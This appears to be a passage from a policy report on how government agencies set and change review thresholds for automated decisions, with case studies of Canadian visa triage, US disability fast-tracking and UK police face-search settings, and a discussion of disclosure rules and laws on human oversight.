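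Benefit agencies can run randomised trials too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors through Predictive Modeling* (2026) is the registration of a Yale trial on choosing food-stamp cases for review, planned for August 2026 to March 2027. It compares a predictive model with the current rules, which select cases mainly by benefit size. The trial is meant to show which cases are worth reviewing, not how many can safely go without review.

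Outcomes are the hardest part of a breast-screening trial to copy for benefit claims. A woman whose cancer the radiologists missed usually falls ill, and her diagnosis is recorded in a cancer registry whether or not anyone flagged her mammogram. Researchers therefore learn about errors among the cases that everyone passed, which avoids the selective labels problem. Benefit claims have no such registry, so the agency has to find the errors itself by fully re-examining claims from both groups.

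Moving the invented threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the share of wrong decisions reaching claimants from 3.06% to 3.9%. This 27% increase is larger than the Swedish researchers were prepared to accept for interval cancers. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the agency would need to re-examine about 7,500 random claims in each group, or 15,000 in total, compared with the 504 covered by Canada's random check.

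A much cheaper design randomises only the claims scoring between 0.90 and 0.95, since the two thresholds treat all other claims the same way. The agency sends half of these claims to officers and lets the system settle the rest. If officers catch 80% of errors, 1.4% of the claims they review will still be wrong, compared with 7% of those the system settles. About 200 re-examinations in each half would be enough to show a gap that large. The re-examiners must not know which claims an officer has already seen, or they may check those less closely.

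The cheaper version of the trial would miss any effect on the claims that officers still review. Officers with 15,000 fewer cases a year might read the remaining ones more carefully, or the agency might employ fewer officers and leave them as hurried as before. To find out, the agency would have to keep re-examining a sample of these claims after the trial has ended and the new threshold has become routine.

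## What agencies write down about their thresholds

The Swedish researchers published their cut-off and kept it fixed until the trial ended. Agencies handling live cases rarely work under such a rule, so outsiders who suspect that a threshold has moved have to rely on official documents. To be useful, these would need to show that a threshold exists, its value, who may change it and when it last changed. Agencies often disclose that they sort cases and roughly who controls the sorting, but they seldom disclose the value or the dates of changes.

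### How Canada sorts visitor visa applications

The Canadian Bar Association counted 23 published impact assessments of federal automated systems, 10 of them from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), which decides visa applications. IRCC's visitor visa system is therefore a fair test of how much official disclosure reveals. The department began using the system in 2018 for online applications from China and India. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, it updated the models for those two countries in January 2022 and added a third for all other countries.

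Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* describes how IRCC sorts applications, based on documents that IRCC released under the access-to-information law. An application first goes through "officer rules", which IRCC's Beijing office wrote for the Chinese applications. It then goes through "model rules", which software derived from past decisions. The software builds a decision tree, splitting old applications by one characteristic after another until it reaches groups, called leaves, in which officers mostly made the same decision. Every new application falls into exactly one leaf. IRCC uses "confidence threshold" to mean how reliably a leaf's rule leads to one outcome. The law firm's account gives no values for these thresholds.

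IRCC still has to choose how reliable a rule must be before the system may act on it. In an invented example, officers approved 985 of 1,000 past applications from retired repeat visitors and 960 of 1,000 from salaried first-time visitors. If IRCC requires 95% reliability, the system approves both groups. At 97%, all the first-time visitors go to an officer. Raising the requirement to 98% changes nothing further. These percentages measure only what officers decided, not whether the visitors went home on time.

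The automatic approval covers eligibility, which includes whether the applicant can pay for the trip and is likely to leave Canada afterwards. An officer then checks the applicant's admissibility, mainly security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the eligibility approval, as IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains. Applications that are not automatically approved get a full review, and only officers can refuse them.

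IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives one example of a simple case, an applicant whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. It reports an 87% reduction in the time spent assessing eligibility for such files. IRCC also sends "a certain percentage" of the automatically approved applications for full human review, to check that the system works as intended. This resembles a random check, but IRCC doesn't state the percentage.

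An officer handles every file, so the automated share is zero on paper. But on a routine file, nobody has to assess whether the visitor is likely to go home. IRCC can truthfully say that officers make every final decision no matter where it sets the reliability requirement, so the public can't tell from that statement whether the requirement has changed.

Canada's most automated travel check has even less documentation. Visitors who don't need a visa apply for an electronic travel authorization, and the system approves most applications within minutes, according to a May briefing by IRCC (2025). The Government of Canada lists no impact assessment for it, because IRCC built it before the requirement existed.

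### What the impact assessment asks

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire that rates a system from level 1 to level 4. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the visa system's assessment with what applicants wrote online. The questionnaire has 65 questions on risk, nine of which allow a long answer, and 41 on precautions. The visa system was rated level 2, meaning moderate and reversible effects. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada reported that it keeps an audit trail, a log of changes and a log of overrides, but it has not published many of these materials.

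IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) reproduces the questions for a related system, which sorts work permit applications using rules written by staff. A log of all changes earns two points for precautions, a record of which version handled each case earns two more, and a log of overrides earns one. The questions do not require IRCC to state a cut-off or the share of applications that the system will approve, so IRCC could double that share without changing its answers.

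IRCC answered "No" when asked whether the algorithm would be a trade secret, which added nothing to the risk score. In the same form, it wrote that the rules "may not be disclosed to the public". Both statements can be accurate, since a government can keep rules confidential without treating them as a trade secret, but that confidentiality does not affect the score.

In the work permit form, IRCC also gave an existing backlog as a reason for automating, and said that it could not deliver the service in a timely or efficient way without the system. The federal directive behind the assessments allows level 2 decisions "without direct human involvement", and Canada's immigration act also allows automated systems to make decisions. Officers therefore keep the final say because IRCC has chosen that arrangement, and the directive would not stop it from choosing differently for a level 2 system.

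Level 2 also requires a peer review. The National Research Council reviewed the visa system in 2018, praised the decision tree for its transparency and endorsed retraining the models every three months. It suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. This was sensible, since anyone with access can read a tree's rules.

However, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) notes that the review predates the 2019 directive and doesn't cover everything the directive asks about. The review also predates the worldwide expansion, which IRCC (2022) announced three days after publishing the assessment. If IRCC has kept to the three-month retraining cycle, it produced about twelve versions of the models between that announcement and the end of 2024. Each retraining can move applicants into different leaves and so change who is approved automatically.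 The Open Government Portal shows that the assessment's record was modified in January 2025, but the date doesn't show whether the sorting changed.

Systems with lower scores face fewer requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put a machine-learning tool that manages Employment Insurance workload at level 1, which requires neither a peer review nor a notice to claimants.

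### A tightening without a number

IRCC temporarily reduced its screening requirements for visitor visas to clear the backlog left by Covid. It revoked the policy in December 2023, saying that many applicants had misused it. The looser screening was a response to workload, but the department adopted it openly as a policy, so it doesn't count as automation creep.

IRCC tightened its screening in summer 2024, and three official documents mention changes to how it sorted applications. In its *Temporary Resident Integrity Strategy* (2024), prepared for a parliamentary committee, IRCC wrote that "we have also adjusted our case triaging". In a March 2025 briefing for the minister, IRCC (2025) referred to "changes to risk triaging". Two months later, it wrote that it had "adjusted its use of automation on certain visitor applications". None of these documents identifies the rule that changed or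 states how many extra applications went to officers.

The May briefing does include monthly workload figures for visitor visas, which show when the tightening happened in relation to the backlog.

| End of month | Applications waiting | Applications processed that month |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 757,163 | 365,022 |
| August 2024 | 858,603 | 241,735 |
| November 2024 | 645,550 | 309,487 |
| February 2025 | 406,017 | 244,104 |

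IRCC tightened its threshold while its queue was near a two-year high, although the queueing model predicts a looser threshold as the queue grows. It probably did so because its errors had become visible. A claimant like Dana may never notice an underpayment, but a visitor who claims asylum or crosses illegally into the United States shows up in official statistics. US apprehensions of people crossing from Canada rose from 809 in January 2024 to 3,437 in June, and the American government was pressing Canada about the crossings. This suggests that an agency can resist pressure to process cases faster when someone with influence notices its mistakes.

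The extra scrutiny made applicants wait longer. Average processing time rose from 83 days in the third quarter of 2024 to 143 days by February 2025. The queue shrank partly because fewer people applied, with 40% fewer applications in January 2025 than a year earlier. The overall refusal rate rose by 16% in 2024. These figures don't show how much of the tightening came from automation, because IRCC also gave officers new guidance and increased its fraud investigations. The briefings don't include the share of applications that the system approved each month, which would separate these effects.

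### What applicants can find out

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, of which about 5% (roughly 160) were specifically about visitor visas. People compared bank balances, property and passports to work out what IRCC wanted. One asked why it had refused a transit visa to a friend who declared C$1,500 for a four-hour layover. Others used the official processing times to estimate their own waits, often around a wedding or a birth.

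These posts are weak evidence about the review threshold. Reddit users aren't representative, and people with quick approvals have less reason to post. Officers issued the refusals discussed in the posts, so applicants were mostly guessing at officers' standards rather than the software's. Das and colleagues acknowledge that applicants rarely described the system. The study shows more convincingly that explanations written for auditors don't help an applicant understand a decision.

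Applicants can't easily find out how the system sorted their file. Jagannathan's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* quotes a lawyer who says there is no formal way to challenge the classification and no simple note of it in the records applicants can request. In a 2021 pilot for spousal applications, IRCC deleted the sorting reports after officers had used them, according to Meurrens Law. IRCC told Jagannathan that its tools do not make or alter decisions, but its web page describes tools that help officers "by making some decisions". The statement to Jagannathan probably refers to final decisions.

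Applicants can ask IRCC to reconsider a refusal, but CILA (2025), an association of immigration lawyers, says most requests get only an automatic acknowledgement. It also reports that IRCC increasingly refuses applications again on the same grounds after a court has set aside the first refusal. These lawyers represent people with grievances, so they see the worst cases. Applicants can also seek judicial review, but in *Luk v. Canada* (2024) the Federal Court held that using algorithms to process applications is not in itself unfair. Applicants therefore have to show a fault in the particular decision, and those who were wrongly approved have no reason to challenge it.

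### British records and American duties

UK departments publish algorithmic transparency records, which describe a tool in free text. These records are the source for the ICO's 80% cut-off and for DWP's accounts of its letter scanner, its model for benefit advances and its medical matching. In the medical matching record, DWP admitted that staff had not started the planned sample checks. A Canadian form would probably have recorded only a "yes" or "no" about quality assurance. Free text is harder to compare and depends more on the agency's candour, but it can show that a planned check is not being done.

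The White House budget office set rules for "high-impact" federal AI in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. The rules apply when a system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it once it is in use, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

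The British approach gives outsiders a description of the tool but doesn't require the tool to meet any performance standard. The American approach imposes duties, but outsiders mostly can't check whether they are met. Neither requires an agency to publish a dated record of its thresholds over time.

### Does the law limit a later change?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The policy scholar Ben Green points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that any nominal human involvement might be enough to escape the restriction. An agency therefore has a reason to add a reviewer who only clicks "approve".

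In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a loan applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored the applicant. SCHUFA argued that the decision was the lender's. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefit office whose officers nearly always follow a score, even if they sign every letter.

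Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used for benefits and visas. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and visas.

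The UK has moved toward allowing more automation. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets agencies make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as they inform the person affected and let that person respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which many disability claims contain.

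New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill was introduced in May 2026. The Green Party (2026), which opposes the bill, says it would allow automated decisions on any benefit question. If that is right and the bill adds no other limits, the benefits agency could lawfully set a threshold that sends no cases to an officer.

None of the rules already adopted caps the automated share or requires an agency to publicly justify a new threshold, though a large enough change might trigger provisions in some of them.

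| Rule | What a looser threshold might trigger |
|---|---|
| GDPR and its UK version | A fresh look at the data protection impact assessment, if the risk to people has changed |
| EU AI Act | A new conformity assessment, if the change is a "substantial modification" that the maker hadn't planned for |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Action on any harm that continued monitoring detects |
| Canada's directive | An updated impact assessment, if the system's functionality or scope has changed |

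In each case, the agency or its supplier makes the first judgement about whether the change is big enough. A cut from 0.95 to 0.80 would be hard to describe as routine, but a series of two-point cuts might never be judged big enough. Under the AI Act, a supplier could also include a wide range of thresholds in its original plan, so that later changes within that range would need no new assessment.

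American administrative law might impose a stronger limit. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether an algorithm that binds the officials deciding cases is internal guidance or a legislative rule, and considers the question unsettled. An agency can amend guidance without publishing anything, but it must put a legislative rule out for public comment. If courts treated a review threshold as a legislative rule, an agency would have to give public notice every time it loosened the threshold. Tightening the threshold after discovering errors would also be slow, which is a reason not to put the number itself into a regulation.

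### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Most of these laws assume that a person who reviews a system's output can catch its mistakes. Green tested that assumption against research on how people use algorithms. Of the 41 policy documents Green surveyed, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that people generally can't provide the oversight that any of the three kinds of policy expects. In one study Green cites, London police judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically in ways that made decisions worse, such as detaining more people.

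Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. Green also describes an older problem in which agencies adopt algorithms because they outperform staff, then ask the same staff to judge the algorithms' work.

The more serious charge is that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. Agencies answer doubts about an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong. After a wrongful arrest in Detroit that began with a false face match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen the software. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then defended it from criticism by calling it merely a "second opinion".

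Green sees the same contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. There is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change a sentence, but if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not protect against its errors.

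Green's argument applies to review thresholds. An agency can satisfy a rule requiring a human decision at any threshold, as long as someone signs at the end, as IRCC's officers do. The rule can reassure the public while the agency reduces how much that person examines. Jagannathan quotes a lawyer who cites internal figures suggesting that IRCC's officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application.

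The evidence against reviewers is more mixed than Green's conclusion implies. Green acknowledges a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Later exceptions include the Dutch civil servants who showed no automation bias and the Swedish radiologists, who first read high-scoring images unaided. Green considers that kind of design promising, because asking people for a preliminary answer has improved results in experiments, but doubts that design can remove the problem entirely.

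A manager with a backlog could also cite Green in favour of loosening the threshold, since sending fewer cases to reviewers does little harm if they add little. But Green argues that an algorithm nobody trusts to work alone shouldn't be used at all. Under Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", the agency would have to show evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the proposed human review works. The public would then review and approve this justification before the agency could start using the algorithm.

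Haim is sceptical of outside control of agencies because courts see only occasional cases and legislators can't specify in advance which safeguards will work. In Haim's view, internal rules have often done more than outside control to improve decisions, so agencies should write rules for how staff use an algorithm's output and keep evaluating them. The weakness is that the managers who would write the rules are also responsible for clearing the backlog.

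The two proposals, public approval before launch and internal evaluation, complement each other fairly well. Approval alone wouldn't detect a threshold that changed a year later, and internal evaluation might detect the change without anyone outside the agency finding out. An approval that specified the threshold and the tested error rate, and lapsed if either changed by more than a set amount, would connect the two. It would add work to every change, including improvements, so the permitted amount would need to leave room for ordinary adjustments.

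### Should the number be public?

IRCC says it keeps its rules internal to prevent fraud and protect security. This is a good argument for withholding the rules themselves, because if applicants learned that the system approved anyone with a certain bank balance and a return ticket, some agents would arrange both. IRCC did reveal that a recent visit to Canada can make a file routine, but such a visit is hard to fake because the department holds the record.

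Knowing that a benefit agency uses a cut-off of 0.95 wouldn't help a claimant cheat if they can't see their score or how the system calculates it. It could help someone who submits many slightly different applications and compares the results, particularly if a quick approval shows which ones avoided review. Publishing the overall share of automated decisions is safer than publishing the cut-off. A notice that the share rose from 50% to 65% in March would alert the public to a change without telling any claimant how to avoid review. Separate figures for each country or type of claim would be riskier, since they would show fraudsters where checks were lightest.

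Das and colleagues argue that secrecy also hinders fraud control, because applicants who must guess the criteria may present their circumstances strategically or misrepresent them, which gives officers more to verify and slows everyone down. Confidentiality also discourages staff from talking to researchers. For *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, Nalbandian (2021) contacted 198 people who worked for IRCC or the country's refugee board, and 89% did not take part, many because they feared sharing confidential information.

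Other authorities also withhold their cut-offs, including those for US disability claims and UK police face searches. An agency with a good reason for secrecy could still give an independent auditor its dated log of thresholds, and publish the share of decisions it automates and the results of random checks. German tax law already requires such checks. This should take little work for IRCC, which says it already logs changes to its system. Publishing the share of visitor applications that the system approved in the months before and after the summer of 2024 would show how much work the tightening returned to officers. Fraudsters would learn little from it that they couldn't already learn from the rise in refusals.

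## Thresholds changed for workload or results: US disability claims and UK police face searches

IRCC admitted changing how it sorts visa applications but didn't say which rule or cut-off it changed. In two other cases, outsiders know that the threshold changed and why. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) gave each state office its own cut-off for fast-tracking disability claims, so that every office would get about the same amount of urgent work. British police chiefs raised the cut-off for face searches because the software was biased, then lowered it within weeks because officers were getting too few possible suspects.

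### A different cut-off in each office

SSA runs the main disability benefits in the United States. State offices make the first medical decision on each claim, usually in about three months. Since 2008, SSA's Quick Disability Determination scheme has used a statistical model nationwide to find claims that staff will very probably approve and whose medical evidence is easy to get.

The model uses only the information in the claimant's electronic application and gives the claim a score between 0.0001 and 0.9999. If the score reaches the threshold, the state office assigns the claim within one working day to an adjudicator who is experienced in priority cases. Other claims may wait until someone is free. The adjudicator applies the same medical standards to a fast-tracked claim as to any other and can still refuse it. The automated share of decisions is therefore zero, and the threshold, which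 is set according to workload, only affects which claims go first.

*The Social Security Administration's Selection Process for Quick Disability Determinations* (2012), a report by SSA's Office of the Inspector General, describes how the agency chose its thresholds. SSA considered a single national threshold but found it would give some offices far more fast-track work than others. It decided separate thresholds were fairer because they would make workloads roughly equal. It then adjusted them in small steps to suit its strategic goals, the number of claims in its budget and the model's performance in each office. The national target was to identify 5% of new claims through either the model or Compassionate Allowances, a separate scheme for diseases that always qualify.

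Each office applies the capacity rule separately. This is fair to the staff but unfair to claimants, because the same score could put one claimant at the front of the queue in one state and leave another waiting elsewhere.

The inspectors obtained the scores of every claim that reached the state offices in two separate months.

| | May 2010 | September 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims sent to state offices | 245,382 | 285,981 |
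| Claims fast-tracked | 8,946 (3.6%) | 15,270 (5.3%) |
| Lowest score that got a claim fast-tracked | 0.7500 | 0.6025 |
| Other claims that scored at least as high | 3,692 | 9,176 |

In one pair of claims from May 2010, SSA fast-tracked a claim that scored 0.7500 but left one of the same type in another state, which scored 0.8866, in the ordinary queue. The inspectors did not publish the thresholds, which SSA treats as sensitive, but the scores show that one office's cut-off was 0.75 or lower and the other's was above 0.8866. The inspectors picked their examples by hand, so the gap may be larger than usual. Most of the fast-tracked claims from that month took 20 days or less, compared with 4% of the others. Another 28% of the others took more than 90 days.

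The figure of 9,176 for September 2011 overstates the unfairness. SSA had installed a new model at the end of July and replaced the office thresholds with standard ones for four types of claim, such as claims for children. A child's claim could therefore miss its own threshold and still outscore a fast-tracked claim of another type. Only 1,046 of the claims left out had scored above the standard threshold for their type, while 227 fast-tracked claims had scored below theirs. These exceptions occurred because SSA had temporarily adjusted some offices' thresholds to avoid sudden changes in their fast-track work. It ended the adjustments in December 2011, and since then the same four thresholds have applied in every state.

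The lowest fast-tracked score fell from 0.75 to 0.60 between the two months, but the scores came from different models, so the drop doesn't prove that SSA had become less selective. A score of 0.60 from the new model might be equivalent to 0.75 from the old one.

### A target that kept rising

SSA's announced target for the share of claims it fast-tracks rose from 3.8% in fiscal 2009 to a permanent 6.5% in fiscal 2015. SSA raised the target in steps as it found it could fast-track more claims "without sacrificing adjudicative accuracy", according to *Quick Disability Determination Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022). Unless the model improves or claimants become more seriously ill, SSA can meet a higher target only by lowering the threshold.

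The share of claims fast-tracked kept rising after the target stopped, from 6.3% in fiscal 2015 to 7.4% in 2019 and 7.1% in 2020. From 2015 to 2020, total claims fell by 20% but fast-tracked claims fell by only 10%. The capacity rule would produce this pattern if offices kept roughly the same capacity for urgent work while their other work shrank. But a fixed threshold could give the same result if the mix of claims changed. Children's claims are more likely to be fast-tracked, but they made up a smaller part of the total in 2020 than in 2015, so they don't explain the rise, though a better model or sicker applicants might. SSA could settle the question by publishing when it changed the model or the thresholds, without giving the values.

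The best sign that the model finds urgent cases is the death rate among fast-tracked claimants. Among adults who applied in fiscal 2015 and whose claims SSA approved, 32.1% of those on the fast track died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Selecting claims just to improve the statistics would not produce a gap like that. However, the comparison leaves out fast-tracked claims that adjudicators refused, and it covers only one year's applicants. It also can't show whether the claims that a lower threshold would add are as urgent as those already above it. To find out, SSA would need the approval and death rates of claims just above the cut-off for each year.

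SSA also commissioned Abt Associates to study whether the fast track was biased by race, ethnicity, sex, age or medical condition. The study, which ended in fiscal 2023, found differences in selection rates but couldn't establish whether they reflected bias in the process, according to SSA's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Bias Investigation Project*. The agency adds that, in Abt's view, the process itself is not the source of the differences, because it begins only after the claimant has completed an application.

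That reasoning is weak. Two equally ill people can get different scores because one described the illness more fully. SSA's staff instructions, *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), tell staff to be careful with abbreviations because the software "requires complete information". If some groups tend to give shorter answers or have fewer doctors to list, the model makes them wait longer. The difference may begin in the application, but SSA chose to let it affect the queue.

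### How the police search for a face

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from CCTV or a video doorbell, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Face-matching software from the company Cognitec gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns the custody photographs that score above a threshold. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms.

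The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested this software for the Home Office, the department responsible for policing, and described the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The researchers photographed 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, and added about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. They ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was in this collection and 3,914 for people whose picture was not. Any result from the second group of searches is a false match.

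| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. That ratio, which newspapers highlighted, is a poor guide to choosing a threshold. At 0.70 the ratio is only about five to one, but a search for a Black woman who isn't in the collection returns somebody else 72% of the time. Raising the threshold widens the relative gap between groups but sharply reduces false matches for all of them. At 0.90 the test produced no false matches, and the system missed about one in 12 of the people who were in the collection.

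The test pictures were much better than a typical CCTV frame. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test collection, and each extra photograph is another chance for a lookalike to score above the threshold. At any given threshold, real searches therefore probably produce more false matches than in the table, and fewer correct ones because a blurred face scores lower.

### From 56% to 14%

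Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an article by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, gives this account based on internal NPCC documents. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, later gave slightly different dates. According to the summary of its findings in Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the NPCC told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month.

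The documents record that the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14% under the higher threshold. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, counted 252,798 searches in 2024, or about 21,000 a month. At that rate, searches returning a possible match would have dropped from about 12,000 a month to about 3,000.

The Home Office and the NPCC refuse to say what the threshold is now. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that, at the setting police use, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the collection. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate, which suggests that the current threshold is in that range. If so, police returned to a setting at which the test found a large gap between groups.

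It is hard to tell how many useful leads the higher threshold removed. If half of all searches were for someone whose photograph is in the database, the laboratory's figures imply that a threshold of 0.75 would return a result in 56% of searches and a threshold of 0.90 in 46%. The actual share fell to 14%. One possible explanation is that most of the lost results were false matches from the much larger database, which would make the reversal indefensible. Another is that the software gives low scores to blurred pictures of the right person. In that case police were losing real suspects, and the reversal would be understandable.

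Police could have found out by sampling the searches that returned a result only at the lower threshold and following each to the end of the investigation. Nobody seems to have done this. HMICFRS found that forces often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used face searches and generally couldn't show that the searches had improved their performance.

In a benefit office, a manager under pressure would change the threshold so that staff had fewer cases to check. Police forces instead asked for the return of the thousands of lists of faces that the higher threshold had spared their operators each month. By the definitions used for benefit claims, the higher threshold loosened review and the reversal tightened it, since more candidates now went to a person. But Dana gains when an officer opens the file, whereas a person whose photograph appears in a police search becomes a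 possible suspect. The forces wanted results, and would have pressed for the change even if they had plenty of operators.

The policing minister had added to that pressure in October 2023 by writing to all chief constables to encourage them to double their searches of the database, according to a government letter published by UK Parliament. The Home Office commissioned the bias test that winter, alongside work to increase face searching significantly. A setting that left most searches without a result would have been hard to reconcile with that campaign.

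### Why the police wanted the lower threshold

The NPCC documents acknowledge that the higher threshold significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex. But they also describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and report forces' complaints that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". A missed match can leave a violent offender free. The government's letter to Parliament describes a man who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police ran a face search on the CCTV pictures and arrested him within 48 hours, and he received a life sentence. Searches also help police identify missing people and the dead.

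The Home Office has further reasons for thinking the bias does little harm at the present setting. The software makes no decisions. Officers must treat a match as intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, and not as evidence. A trained operator and an investigator both look at the faces, and the investigator must find other evidence before acting. These safeguards existed before the test. Afterwards, police reissued the training and guidance and updated their equality assessments, while the Home Office bought new software and asked HMICFRS to inspect how forces use face searches. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

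HMICFRS also considers the tool valuable. Its report *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* notes that face searches have reduced the need for police to circulate people's pictures in the media. This improves privacy, including for people whom police would have wrongly suspected.

The Home Office's defence, however, depends on the human checks, and checks that work equally well for both groups would reduce the number of wrong matches without changing the ratio between the groups. Suppose police run 10,000 searches for Black women and 10,000 for white women, none of whom is in the database, with the false-match rates found in the test at 0.80. The software returns wrong candidates in 990 searches for Black women and 10 for white women. If operators and investigators throw out 95% of the wrong candidates in both groups, about 50 remain in the first group and perhaps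 one in the second.

The checks also work less well than the policy assumes. HMICFRS found investigators who acted on a match without corroborating it. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal standard for identifying someone, and nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on face recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users replied, so these shares are rough.

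Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches, which could reveal such problems. According to NPCC figures for England and Wales in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, only two forces had audited the correct number, 22 had sent no return or an incomplete one, and seven hadn't appointed an auditor.

At least one search has led police to arrest a man over a burglary in a town he had never visited. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, aged 26, at home in Southampton after their software matched him to footage of the burglary, which took place 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. The case doesn't show what the threshold contributed, since a strict threshold can also let a lookalike through. HMICFRS couldn't establish whether the software's bias had led to any wrongful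 arrests. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said there was no evidence of harm, but that this was "more by luck than design", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, asked whether the tool is useful only if its users accept the bias, and called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The 14% figure is not enough to answer that question, because at the higher threshold police still had about 3,000 searches a month with a possible match, and those were the most reliable ones. Police could also have kept the higher threshold for routine thefts and used the lower one for murders and missing people, with an extra check on every result.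 Neither the NPCC documents as reported nor the Home Office's published reasons mention such a compromise.

### The replacement that slipped to 2027

In December 2025 the Home Office said it would test Idemia's new software in early 2026 and expected police to be using it that year. By November 2026 the date had moved to 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Big Brother Watch, an anti-surveillance campaign group, complained that month that police were still using the old algorithm "at biased settings". The return to the lower threshold, which was meant to be temporary, has therefore lasted two years.

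Better software could end the conflict by separating the right face from a lookalike more clearly, so that a strict threshold would still find most suspects. The laboratory's tests found settings at which the Idemia software is highly accurate and shows no significant difference between groups, but the results hold only at those settings. The Home Office says in its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests that policing can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy", which leaves the decision with the people who reversed the last one.

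The government also plans a law on police face recognition that would require independent evidence that the software isn't biased and let an independent regulator pause its use. The regulator would also need to know the threshold, because a test at 0.90 is weak evidence of how the same software performs at 0.75.

### Thresholds for live cameras

Police also use live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. For this use, there is national guidance on the threshold. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) lets a senior officer in each force decide how many false alerts are acceptable, and suggests that no more than one passer-by in 1,000 should trigger a false alert. It warns that forces that focus too much on finding everyone on the list may get more false alerts than they can manage.

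The suggested limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned is generous. The Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024-25, of which 10 were false. That was 0.0003% of the faces scanned, which implies more than three million faces. At the suggested limit, there would have been over 3,000 false alerts, more than the number of genuine ones.

UK police forces have changed their thresholds for live facial recognition in documents that outsiders can find. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police raised its minimum from 0.6 to 0.64, the value the National Physical Laboratory recommends, in July 2024. South Wales Police also uses 0.64 and lets officers go lower only "with a full rationale". No law sets a minimum. POST attributes the Metropolitan Police's 2024-25 results to a threshold of 0.6, apparently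 missing the change. Such mistakes are easy to make because no agency keeps a public, dated list of thresholds.

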